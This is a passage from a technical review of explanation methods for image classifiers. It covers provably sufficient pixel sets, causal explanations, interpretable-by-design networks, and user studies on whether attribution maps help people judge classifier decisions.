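Some trained networks also appear to be much simpler than the functions in the proofs. Günther and colleagues cite research in which image classifiers with low curvature reached high accuracy, and other studies in which networks trained to resist small changes had gradients that were easier for people to interpret. For such a network, a gradient may support conclusions about a useful range of similar pictures.

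The objection is therefore right that the theorems do not show any particular map to be misleading, but it gives the reader of a map no reason to trust the conclusion. That reason has to come from evidence about the classifier, such as a measured limit on its curvature, and the map does not show whether such a limit holds. The two-wheel example shows that the same ambiguity arises without strange functions.

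## Pixel sets that fix the class, and classifiers built to show their reasons

An attribution map does not guarantee how the classifier will treat other pictures. Some researchers therefore look for a set of pixels that fixes the class even if the rest of the picture changes. Others train classifiers whose last steps are simple enough for people to read.

### Sets of pixels with a proof

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a set of pixels sufficient if keeping those pixels as they are guarantees the class while every other pixel varies by up to a chosen amount ε. Let x be the photograph, S the set, and x̃ any picture whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. The set is sufficient if

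class(x_S, x̃_rest) = class(x) for every such x̃.

The left side is the class of a picture whose pixels in S come from x and whose other pixels come from x̃. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one pixel from it breaks the guarantee. A minimal sufficient set is also called an *abductive explanation*.

A minimal set need not be the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features. Features 2 and 3 are sufficient together but neither is sufficient alone, so they form a minimal set, even though feature 1 is sufficient by itself and forms a smaller one.

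The basic algorithm frees one pixel at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains every pixel.
2. Pick a pixel and let it vary by up to ε, along with any pixels already freed.
3. Ask a *verifier*, a program that proves statements about neural networks, whether any allowed combination of changes gives another class.
4. If none does, leave the pixel free. If one does, keep the pixel in the set.
5. Continue until every pixel has had its turn.

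One pass is enough because freeing more pixels only adds ways to change the class, so a pixel that had to stay in the set early on would also have to stay later. The order of the pixels affects the final set, and Bassan and colleagues start with those to which the network is least sensitive.

A toy network in their paper shows how a verifier can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs. The input is (0, 1, 1), and class 2 wins by 46 to 15. If the second and third values stay fixed while the first ranges from 0 to 1, a hidden unit with weights 2, 2 and 1 receives between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the next layer gives between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. These ranges do not overlap, so class 2 wins whatever the first value is.

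Ranges computed this way can be wider than the true ones, so an overlap does not prove that the class can change. Exact verifiers can determine whether it can, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging units that behave alike into a smaller network. For each class, the smaller network returns a range that always contains the original network's score. If the ranges show that a pixel can vary safely, the same is true of the original network. If they don't, the program looks for a picture that changes the smaller network's answer and runs the original network on it. If the original's class changes too, the pixel stays in the set. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. It begins with 10% of the original number of units and adds 10% at each step.

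They tested this on handwritten digits, the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and traffic signs. The set sizes are averages after a time limit of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Pictures | Pixels | ε | Set size, merging | Set size, no merging | Time per picture, merging | Time per picture, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784 | 0.01 | 204 | 409 | 122 s | 208 s |
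| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 308 | 449 | 1,181 s | 1,838 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 0.01 | 231 | 502 | 10,235 s | 23,504 s |

When time runs out, pixels that the program has not yet tried remain in the set. The size of the set therefore depends partly on the computer's speed, and a large set does not necessarily mean that the classifier relies on many pixels.

Bassan and colleagues also checked Anchors and SIS, two methods that test candidate sets on sampled pictures but don't prove that the sets are sufficient. At most 25% of the sets from either method were sufficient for the chosen ε. On CIFAR-10, 3% of the Anchors sets and none of the SIS sets were. Anchors took about a second or less per picture. SIS took 323 seconds per digit, longer than computing a set with a proof.

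The networks in these experiments are small. The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 units, or about 400,000 weights, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 4.2 million. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and its usual input has 50,176 pixels, each of which would need at least one call to the verifier.

### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing each pixel separately and freeing every one that passes would be faster, but the result could be wrong. For the classifier that needs only one of the two wheels, removing either wheel alone leaves the class unchanged, but removing both changes it.

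The method in *FAME* accounts for such combinations by adding up the possible effects of the freed pixels. It first calculates the correct class's worst-case lead over each rival, and then how much each pixel could reduce that lead. Suppose the leads over two rivals are 10 and 20. Pixel A could reduce these leads by up to 2 and 8, pixel B by 7 and 4, and pixel C by 3 and 3. Freeing all three could reduce the first lead by 12, which is more than 10, so the class might change. Freeing only A and C reduces the leads by at most 5 and 11, so the class can't change.

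For each pixel, the program finds its largest share of any lead. It repeatedly picks the pixel for which this value is smallest. In this example it frees C, then A, and leaves B in the set. It then recalculates the leads while limiting how many further pixels may vary at once, which tightens the bounds and often frees more pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues tested their method on four small networks, the smallest of which has two hidden layers of 10 units. They ran their method first, then VERIX+, the leading earlier program, and compared the results with those of VERIX+ alone. The average set shrank from 280 to 224 pixels and from 160 to 114 on the two digit networks, and from 338 to 322 on one of the traffic-sign networks. On the other traffic-sign network it grew from 313 to 333, although the paper describes its sets as consistently smaller. The combination was faster on all four networks,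 but on one of them it saved only 0.15 seconds out of about 14.

They also tried a larger network for CIFAR-10, with five convolutional layers and two residual blocks. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of their method freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per picture. The paper also gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, even though its extra step can only free more. The paper does not explain the difference, but the two averages may cover different pictures.

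Without exact methods, the resulting sets are still sufficient, but nobody knows how many of their pixels are unnecessary.

### What a small allowed variation leaves out

A larger ε gives a stronger guarantee. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores values in steps of about 0.004. A proof for changes of up to 0.001, the value for CIFAR-10, therefore covers no other picture that such a file could hold. An ε of 0.01 allows a change of two steps, which few people would notice.

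In these experiments, a free pixel can become only very slightly lighter or darker. Bassan and colleagues show a traffic sign whose interior lies outside the sufficient set, and conclude that the interior is irrelevant to the prediction. Their proof does not support that conclusion, because it covers only changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. Painting the interior black would change its pixels by far more than that, and might change the class.

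A small ε can also leave the most stable classifications with an empty explanation. If no allowed change to the whole picture can alter the class, every pixel can be free, and the minimal set contains no pixels. A user who wanted to know why the picture got its class then learns only that small changes don't alter it. Boumazouza and colleagues left such pictures out of their averages.

The wheel example shows how the answer depends on ε. Suppose both toy classifiers output "bicycle" when the score is at least 0.5, and both wheels are fully visible. Each free wheel can fade by up to ε.

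| ε | Minimal sets if one wheel is enough | Minimal sets if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Empty | Empty |
| 0.4 | Empty | Either wheel |
| 0.6 | Empty | Both wheels |
| 1 | Either wheel | Both wheels |

For example, when both wheels are necessary and ε is 0.4, letting both fade could lower the score to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Fixing one wheel keeps the score at 0.6 or above, so one wheel is a sufficient set. Anyone who took "sufficient" to mean that one wheel is enough for the classification would be wrong.

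At ε = 1, where the wheels may disappear completely, the sets distinguish the two classifiers, which Shapley values could not do. Some definitions of an abductive explanation let the free pixels take any value, but for a real photograph this includes every pattern of coloured noise around the fixed pixels. A set that still fixes the class under all of these patterns would probably have to cover much of the picture.

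### Choosing which alternatives count

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, offer a more flexible definition, based on the theory of actual causality, which studies what it means for one event to have caused another. The user first chooses a set of alternative situations, called contexts. A set of pixels then explains the class if three conditions hold:

- Giving those pixels their values from the photograph produces the class in every context.
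- No smaller part of the set does this.
- At least some of the pixels belong to an actual cause of the class, meaning roughly that the class would have been different if they, and possibly others, had been different.

They prove that the third condition follows from the others if changing one pixel never changes another and if some picture gets a different class. The first assumption is reasonable for most image classifiers, because covering a cat's ear does not change the pixels of its eye.

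The choice of contexts determines what the explanation means. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that if the contexts include every possible picture, these sets are the same as abductive explanations with unlimited variation. At the other extreme, the only context may be a picture with all other pixels black. A single run of the classifier is then enough to check that a set is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

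Chockler and Halpern also allow an explanation to hold with high probability instead of always. This is a problem when findings are rare. Nearly all brain scans show no tumour, so when a classifier labels a scan "no tumour", nearly all scans that share the value of one particular pixel also get this label. That pixel could pass as a good explanation although it gives almost no information about the patient.

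They propose considering only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and demanding a probability very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely sites. If doctors know how small a tumour can be, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that would also work. Chockler and Halpern point out that existing tools cannot produce such explanations. These tools add pixels in order of rank, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no pixel obviously comes first.

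### An approximate search

Finding a minimal set exactly is intractable even when black is the only fill. ReX, a program that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searches for an approximate one:

1. Split the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask different combinations of rectangles and run the classifier on each result.
3. Give each rectangle a *responsibility*. This is 1 if the rectangle is enough for the class by itself, 1/2 if it needs one other, and so on.
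4. Split the responsible rectangles again, and continue until they contain fewer than ten pixels or the pieces all have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat this from 20 random starting splits and average the responsibility of each pixel.
6. Starting with a fully masked picture, restore the pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

ReX doesn't need access to the network's internals and takes about six seconds per picture. The pixel sets it found covered an average of 3.3% of an ImageNet photograph for ResNet-50 and 16.9% for a vision transformer.

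Chockler and colleagues then applied the last step to the rankings of other explainers. With ResNet-50, the resulting sets covered 4.9% of the picture for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME, 40.6% for integrated gradients and 66.9% for KernelSHAP. With the vision transformer, Grad-CAM's figure was 62.8%. ReX has an advantage in this comparison because its ranking is designed for finding small sufficient sets. A large figure for another explainer means only that its ranking is a poor guide to such sets.

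The search is approximate and may leave unnecessary pixels in the set. A more serious limitation is that step 6 tests the class on only one edited picture, with every pixel outside the set masked. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was enough for "ladybug", but restoring 10 or 20 more pixels of the same photograph (the paper gives both figures) changed the class to "eft", a young newt. The complete photograph was classified as "ladybug".

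A set of this kind therefore shows only that the classifier gives this class when it gets these pixels on a black background, which is less than the word "sufficient" suggests. Finding out whether it would do so on a grey background, or with the sky restored, takes further runs. A ReX result covers one picture that differs greatly from the photograph, while a proof gives a guarantee for very many pictures that hardly differ from it.

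### Sufficient and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler call a set necessary if masking it changes the class, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. The wheels give these minimal sets when hiding a wheel means removing it entirely:

| Kind of set | One wheel is enough | Both wheels are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Front alone, or rear alone | Both together |
| Necessary | Both together | Front alone, or rear alone |
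| Complete | Both together | Both together |

The complete set is the same for both classifiers, so it cannot tell them apart. The sufficient and necessary sets can.

A set of pixels can also reproduce the class without reproducing the classifier's confidence. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet-50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with a probability of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels is sufficient for the same label, but with a probability of only 0.04, just enough to rank above the other 999 classes. A larger, complete set raises the probability to 0.757, and when that set is removed, ResNet-50 labels the rest of the photograph "toilet seat".

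Matching the original probability of 0.6 required 82% of the picture. Kelly and Chockler call a complete set *1-complete* if it also matches the original confidence. Here the additional pixels had to lower the probability, even though the network also classifies them as a washbasin on their own.

Across three networks and three collections of photographs, the sufficient sets that ReX found covered about 4% of the picture on average, and the 1-complete sets about 53%. When Grad-CAM or LIME was used to rank the pixels, the 1-complete sets covered 59% and 54%, respectively. So a small sufficient set may explain the choice of class, but usually not the classifier's confidence. Anyone who acts on the probability, such as a doctor who orders a biopsy when it is above 0.5, would need much more of the picture to explain it.

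However, the size of a 1-complete set does not measure the amount of evidence for the class. The program searches for a match to four decimal places, and some of the pixels it adds only correct an overshoot.

### Why one picture can have several valid sets

For the classifier that needs one wheel, the front wheel and the rear wheel are each a minimal sufficient set, so an explainer can correctly return either. Chockler and Halpern describe an election with the same structure, in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Under their definition, each vote by itself explains the victory. They criticise a rival definition that accepts only the three votes together as an explanation, which seems wrong because one vote was enough.

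Photographs often have this redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws. ReX found four separate sufficient sets in a photograph of a starfish. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre was enough by itself, but the front tyre was enough only with a sliver of the rear one.

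The redundancy also affects the deletion test. On the starfish, the classifier's score stayed high for a long time because each of the four regions could support the class. This gave a poor deletion score of 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a bison with only one important region. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a high deletion score can result from a picture having several explanations rather than from a bad map. They therefore don't consider deletion a reliable measure, although ReX also often did worse on it than gradient-based methods.

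Showing only one set can hide a fault in the classifier. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, examined a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet-50 labels "racket". Two of the sets they found included part of the racket, each with a probability of about 0.23. A third was part of the player's shorts, with a probability of 0.25. A user shown only one of these sets would have been reassured or alarmed depending on which it was.

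Listing every set is generally impractical. If a picture has 20 regions and any ten of them are enough, there are 184,756 minimal sets. The same paper proves that finding a second set is no easier in general than finding the first. A single set therefore supports the claim that it would have been enough, but not that the classifier used it or that no other set would have been enough.

### Classifiers that compare pictures with prototypes

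All the methods so far explain an existing classifier that was trained for accuracy. Some researchers, notably Cynthia Rudin, prefer classifiers that are interpretable by design. Three designs are common for images, and in each, part of the explanation is exact because it is a step in the classifier's calculation.

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares parts of a photograph with prototypes taken from training photographs. A CNN first turns the photograph into a grid with a list of numbers in each cell. For each prototype, the network finds the cell whose list is most similar to the prototype's list. The score of a class is a weighted sum of these similarities. The user sees the most similar prototypes next to the matching parts of the photograph, such as one heron's beak beside another.

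The weighted sum is exact, so nobody has to estimate how much each prototype contributed to the score. Chen and colleagues tested the design on cropped photographs of 200 bird species. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks, and more accurate than some of them.

The similarity still needs interpretation, because two lists of numbers can be close for reasons that a person comparing two beaks would not guess. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that faint noise or JPEG compression could distort the comparison and produce matches that make no sense to people. The box around the matching part is also approximate, as in Grad-CAM.

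*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) applies the idea of a sufficient set to the network's internal comparisons instead of the pixels. It finds that the displayed prototypes may not be enough to fix the class, because pictures with the same displayed similarities can get different classes.

Suppose, for example, that "heron" and "stork" have five prototypes each, that a class's score is the sum of its five similarities, and that no similarity can be below 0. The display shows the top three similarities, which are 5, 4 and 3 and all belong to heron prototypes. The other two heron similarities could be 0, for a total of 12, while the five stork similarities could each be just under 3, for a total of almost 15. The classifier could therefore label a picture with this display "stork".

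Now suppose the display adds a fourth heron prototype with a similarity of 2. The heron score is at least 14, and the stork prototypes can reach at most 5 × 2 = 10, since none of them ranked above the fourth heron prototype. The four prototypes therefore fix the class, which the first three did not. Users can't tell from a display with a fixed number of prototypes whether those shown fix the class, although the network could easily compute this.

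Such a check takes much less computation than a proof about pixels because it covers only the last, simple part of the network. For the same reason, it gives no guarantee about which changes to the photograph would preserve the similarities.

### B-cos networks

An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, also takes into account how well the pattern of inputs matches the pattern of weights:

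output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x).

Here w has length 1, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between inputs and weights, and B is a number greater than 1. With inputs of length 1 and B = 2, a good match with a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, and a poor match with a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. An ordinary unit would give 0.9 and 0.3. The poor match is reduced much more, which encourages the weights to line up with patterns that matter for the class, so the explanations tend to look like recognisable parts of objects.

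For any one picture, the layers together amount to a single matrix W(x), and the class scores are W(x) · x. Each pixel's contribution to a class's score is its value times its weight for that class in this matrix. The contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from any constant the network adds at the end. Computing them requires no baseline or sampling.

B-cos versions of several common designs came within about a percentage point of the ordinary versions' accuracy on ImageNet. *B-cosification* (2024) converts already trained networks into B-cos networks, which are often more accurate than those trained from scratch. As with any retraining, the new network's explanations do not apply to the old network's decisions.

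An exact sum still does not predict what happens when the picture changes, because the matrix changes with it. For the classifier that needs both wheels, the toy score a times b equals (b/2) · a + (a/2) · b, so each wheel contributes exactly 0.5 when both are visible. If the front wheel disappears, a becomes 0 and so does the rear wheel's weight, a/2. The score therefore falls to 0, not to the 0.5 that subtracting the front wheel's contribution would give.

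### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, such as "red eyes" or "long beak", and then uses only those predictions to choose the class. If the second stage is a weighted sum, a reader can see exactly how much each concept contributed to the class score. A birdwatcher who sees that the model has missed the red eyes can correct that prediction and get a new answer, which an attribution map does not allow.

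Koh and colleagues tested the design in 2020 on 200 species of birds, with 112 labelled attributes such as wing colour. A model that learned the concepts and the species together misclassified 19.9% of the test pictures, compared with 17.5% for a similar model without concepts. Training the two stages separately raised the error to about 24%. On knee X-rays, however, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The design also requires someone to label the concepts in the training pictures, and its explanations can use only those concepts.

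The concept names are the part that needs interpretation. Margeloiu and colleagues reported in 2021 that concept predictions often did not depend on the part of the picture the name refers to. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in the same year that the scores can carry extra information about the class. For example, a model could score red eyes at 0.91 on a grebe and 0.94 on another bird, and the second stage could learn to tell the species apart by the second decimal.

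The model's explanation for "Western Grebe" may thus be right that the "red eyes" score was high and decided the class, even if the first stage computed that score from the water around the bird. To check which pixels the score depended on, someone would have to explain the score itself, with an attribution map or a sufficient set of pixels.

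## Whether maps help people judge single decisions

Attribution maps, sufficient sets and concept scores are all meant for people to read. Even a perfectly faithful one is of little use to a doctor who cannot tell from it whether to accept the classifier's answer. Researchers have therefore tested maps on people, but their experiments measure different things, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

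| Question | What participants do | Comparison that isolates the map |
|---|---|---|
| Can people predict the classifier's answer? | Guess its answer while it is hidden | People who learned from the same answers without maps |
| Can people tell its right answers from its wrong ones? | See the picture and the answer, then accept or reject it | People who see the same answer without a map |
| Do people make more accurate decisions? | Make their own diagnosis with the classifier's help | People who get the same help without a map |

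Someone who knows that a classifier calls every animal in snow a wolf can predict its answer for any such picture. To know whether that answer is wrong, they also have to be able to tell a husky from a wolf.

The group that sees the classifier's answer without a map matters because the answer alone already helps. Suppose doctors are right about 75% of scans unaided, 85% with the classifier's answer, and 85% with the answer and a map. A study that left out the answer-only group would wrongly attribute the ten-point gain to the map.

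Another problem arises when the same people read each picture twice, first without a map and then with one. A second look alone may improve their answers, so the two studies below can't separate its effect from the map's. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care doctors recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray, then immediately looked at it again with the software's heat map.

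In other studies, people give their opinions of the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings show which maps people find plausible, but a map that raises trust in a wrong answer would also get a high rating. People can also overestimate how well they understand explanations, as 27 ophthalmologists often did in a study described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026).

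### Predicting the classifier's answer

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) shows how to measure how well people predict an AI's answers. Participants looked at time-series plots with a heat map and guessed whether a simulated AI would label each one "Class A" or "Class B". They learned its actual answer after each of 20 practice trials, then made 20 more guesses without feedback. The researchers fixed the AI's answer when they made each plot, so they knew which part of the plot the answer was based on. Nobody knows this for a real network classifying a photograph.

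In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution maps on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. The maps helped people understand the classifier much more in some scenarios than in others. They conclude that improving current attribution methods will not be enough and that users also need other kinds of information.

The best-known success is an experiment with LIME by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned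 that it might be using snow rose from 12 to 25.

This study has no group that took a second look without explanations, but a second look alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change. However, the conditions were favourable, because the classifier had one flaw that was easy to see and name, and nearly half the students had thought of it without any explanation. Maps did much worse in the X-ray tests with signals that nobody suspected. The students also judged the classifier as a whole. Knowing that it relies on snow is a reason to distrust all ten answers, including the eight that were right.

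### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (2021) uses two tasks to test whether explanations help people recognise correct answers. In the agreement task, people see one prediction with its explanation and say how confident they are that the prediction is right. This measures confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for an answer already given. In the distinction task, people compare explanations for several classes and pick the correct class. The main tests used similar bird species, which most people cannot identify, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

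In a study of nearly 1,000 people, explanations including Grad-CAM maps and ProtoPNet's prototypes led participants to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong. The explanations were not distinct enough for participants to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included the comparison group that many studies lack. They showed 320 lay people a photograph, ResNet-34's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of the following:

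- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which marks the pixels that best preserve the class's score
- a map from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object and does not use the classifier at all
- the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network treats as most similar to the photograph

| Shown with the answer and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
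|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM helped people little beyond what the confidence score did, and similar pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, similar pictures and Extremal Perturbation maps made people significantly worse at judging the classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, half of which the researchers had subtly altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every answer would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any group that judged dog breeds.

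Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for an ordinary mix of unaltered ImageNet photographs. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.55 gave 80.8% correct judgements. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a map reached up to 88.8%. People did six to eight points better than the simple rule with all three kinds of map, including the kind that ignored the classifier. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing people's attention to the object, rather than from showing how the classifier reached its answer.

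Similar pictures let people compare the photograph with other examples, which a map does not. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", people who saw three real lorikeets could notice their blue and orange pattern, which the bird in the photograph lacked. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird, as such maps often do whether the label is right or wrong.

This may also be why good localisation did not help much. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three localisation scores had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy. The correlations were close to zero for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of pictures.

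Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, and no researchers did the test without an explanation.

### The radiologists and the factory workers

The strongest evidence for maps comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). All participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each picture, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heat map. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of participants' accuracy on faulty or diseased cases and their accuracy on normal cases.

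In one experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one lesion. Average balanced accuracy was 79.1% for those who saw only the score and 83.8% for those who also saw a map, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The radiologists with maps had about three and a half years more experience on average, but the difference in accuracy remained significant after the researchers adjusted for this.

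In the other experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Their balanced accuracy was 88.6% without maps and 96.3% with them.

The two experiments used different kinds of maps. Senoner and colleagues made the X-ray maps by applying Grad-CAM to a CNN, so these are attribution maps in the usual sense. The factory program was trained only on pictures of faultless boards. It scored each new board by its similarity to them, and its map marked where the board looked different. The larger gain in the factory experiment is therefore not evidence about attribution maps for an image classifier.

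The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without maps, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. The reported averages imply that the share of healthy X-rays they wrongly flagged fell from about 32% to 23%. This is a benefit, since a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan, but it does not mean the maps helped the radiologists notice when the classifier was wrong.

| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
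|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Factory workers, score and map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |

With maps, the factory workers accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while the radiologists accepted more of both. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites the radiologist study as evidence that maps help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the factory workers' results support that conclusion much better.

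A short calculation shows how accepting more of everything can raise accuracy. Let p be the share of cases in which the classifier is right, a the share of its right answers that a person accepts, and r the share of its wrong answers that they reject. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r.

Suppose a map raises the rate at which people accept both right and wrong answers by d. Their accuracy in judging the answers then changes by (2p − 1) · d, where p is the share of answers the classifier gets right. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a ten-point rise in acceptance raises people's accuracy by eight points, although they are no better at spotting mistakes. If it is right only a third of the time, as in the picture set of Nguyen and colleagues, the same rise lowers their accuracy by about three points.

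The X-ray classifier classified 45 of the 50 pictures correctly (90%). By this formula, the radiologists' plain accuracy was about 71% without maps and 79% with them. If the maps had only raised the radiologists' acceptance rate by 9.7 points, equally for right and wrong answers, accuracy would have risen by 7.8 points, nearly the entire improvement.

Neither group knew how accurate the classifier was, so telling them its accuracy might have produced some of the same gain. But leaving the decision to the classifier would not have been safe, because it missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions.

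Each experiment included only five wrong answers by the AI. The figures for how often people accepted wrong answers are therefore based on many people's reactions to very few mistakes, and five different mistakes could have given a different result.

### Clinical studies up to 2026

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven of them included attribution maps. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias. They considered the studies too different for a meta-analysis, so there is no pooled estimate of how much maps help.

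Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a benefit. This count probably overstates the benefit of maps, because it includes gains that came mainly from the classifier's answer. In one such study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the further 0.8 points from adding the map were not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% changed for the worse.

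Several other studies in the review found no benefit. Adding saliency maps to AI predictions did not help 16 orthopaedists make better diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, explanations that showed the tumour's location in increasing detail led to less accurate diagnoses than the simplest version of the AI's output.

A gain in an experiment may not carry over to a hospital. In one study, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 in their normal work. The AI was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. Another study, in clinical settings at three centres, reported a significant improvement.

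Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied the effect of help from a poor classifier. The classifier had done well in laboratory tests but was right about only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. The researchers asked 94 radiographers and students to look for injuries in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants answered first unaided, then with a Grad-CAM map, and later with the classifier's diagnosis.

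The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the classifier was wrong or when students examined cases with a pathology. All groups trusted the classifier less by the end. The same people answered before and after each kind of feedback, so taking a second look could explain part of the improvement. Accepting more of the classifier's answers could explain very little of it, because with a classifier that is right 57% of the time, accepting ten percentage points more of its answers adds only 1.4 points of accuracy.

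Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples or medical concepts more promising than maps. In a study of 16 readers, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a prostate MRI study, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly and detected lesions no better with them. Another prostate MRI study, with seven radiologists, reported more accurate scoring with interactive explanations based on concepts.

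These studies are small and differ in design. The largest one in favour of examples had 118 non-expert participants. It compared LIME and LRP maps with altered pictures that the classifier would label differently. The reported advantages of the altered pictures were in understanding, trust and satisfaction, not in diagnostic accuracy.

### Wrong answers made more convincing

Over-reliance means accepting a classifier's answer when one should have rejected it. Only six of the 51 clinical studies directly tested whether explanations reduced it. Two found that they did, and both used explanations designed to make doctors reconsider. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a map.

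The other results are less encouraging. In one study, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions whatever the explanation's format, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that the AI got wrong. In another, prototypes and concept scores increased six clinicians' confidence in both right and wrong predictions, so the problem is not limited to maps.

Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so errors by an explanation method cannot be the reason. In an eye-tracking study, doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

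Lay people reacted similarly to the dog pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool the classifier. Adding any explanation tended to make people accept the wrong breed more often, and those who saw only the confidence score did best.

Even a faithful map can have this effect. Suppose a classifier misclassifies the shadow of a rib as a lung lesion. The faithful map highlights the shadow, just as it would highlight a real lesion. A radiologist who was unsure about that spot may take the highlight as further evidence of a lesion, although it comes from the same classifier that made the mistake. The map can expose an error if the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image, such as a hospital tag, but not if it relied on the right part and misclassified what was there.

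### Why the results differ

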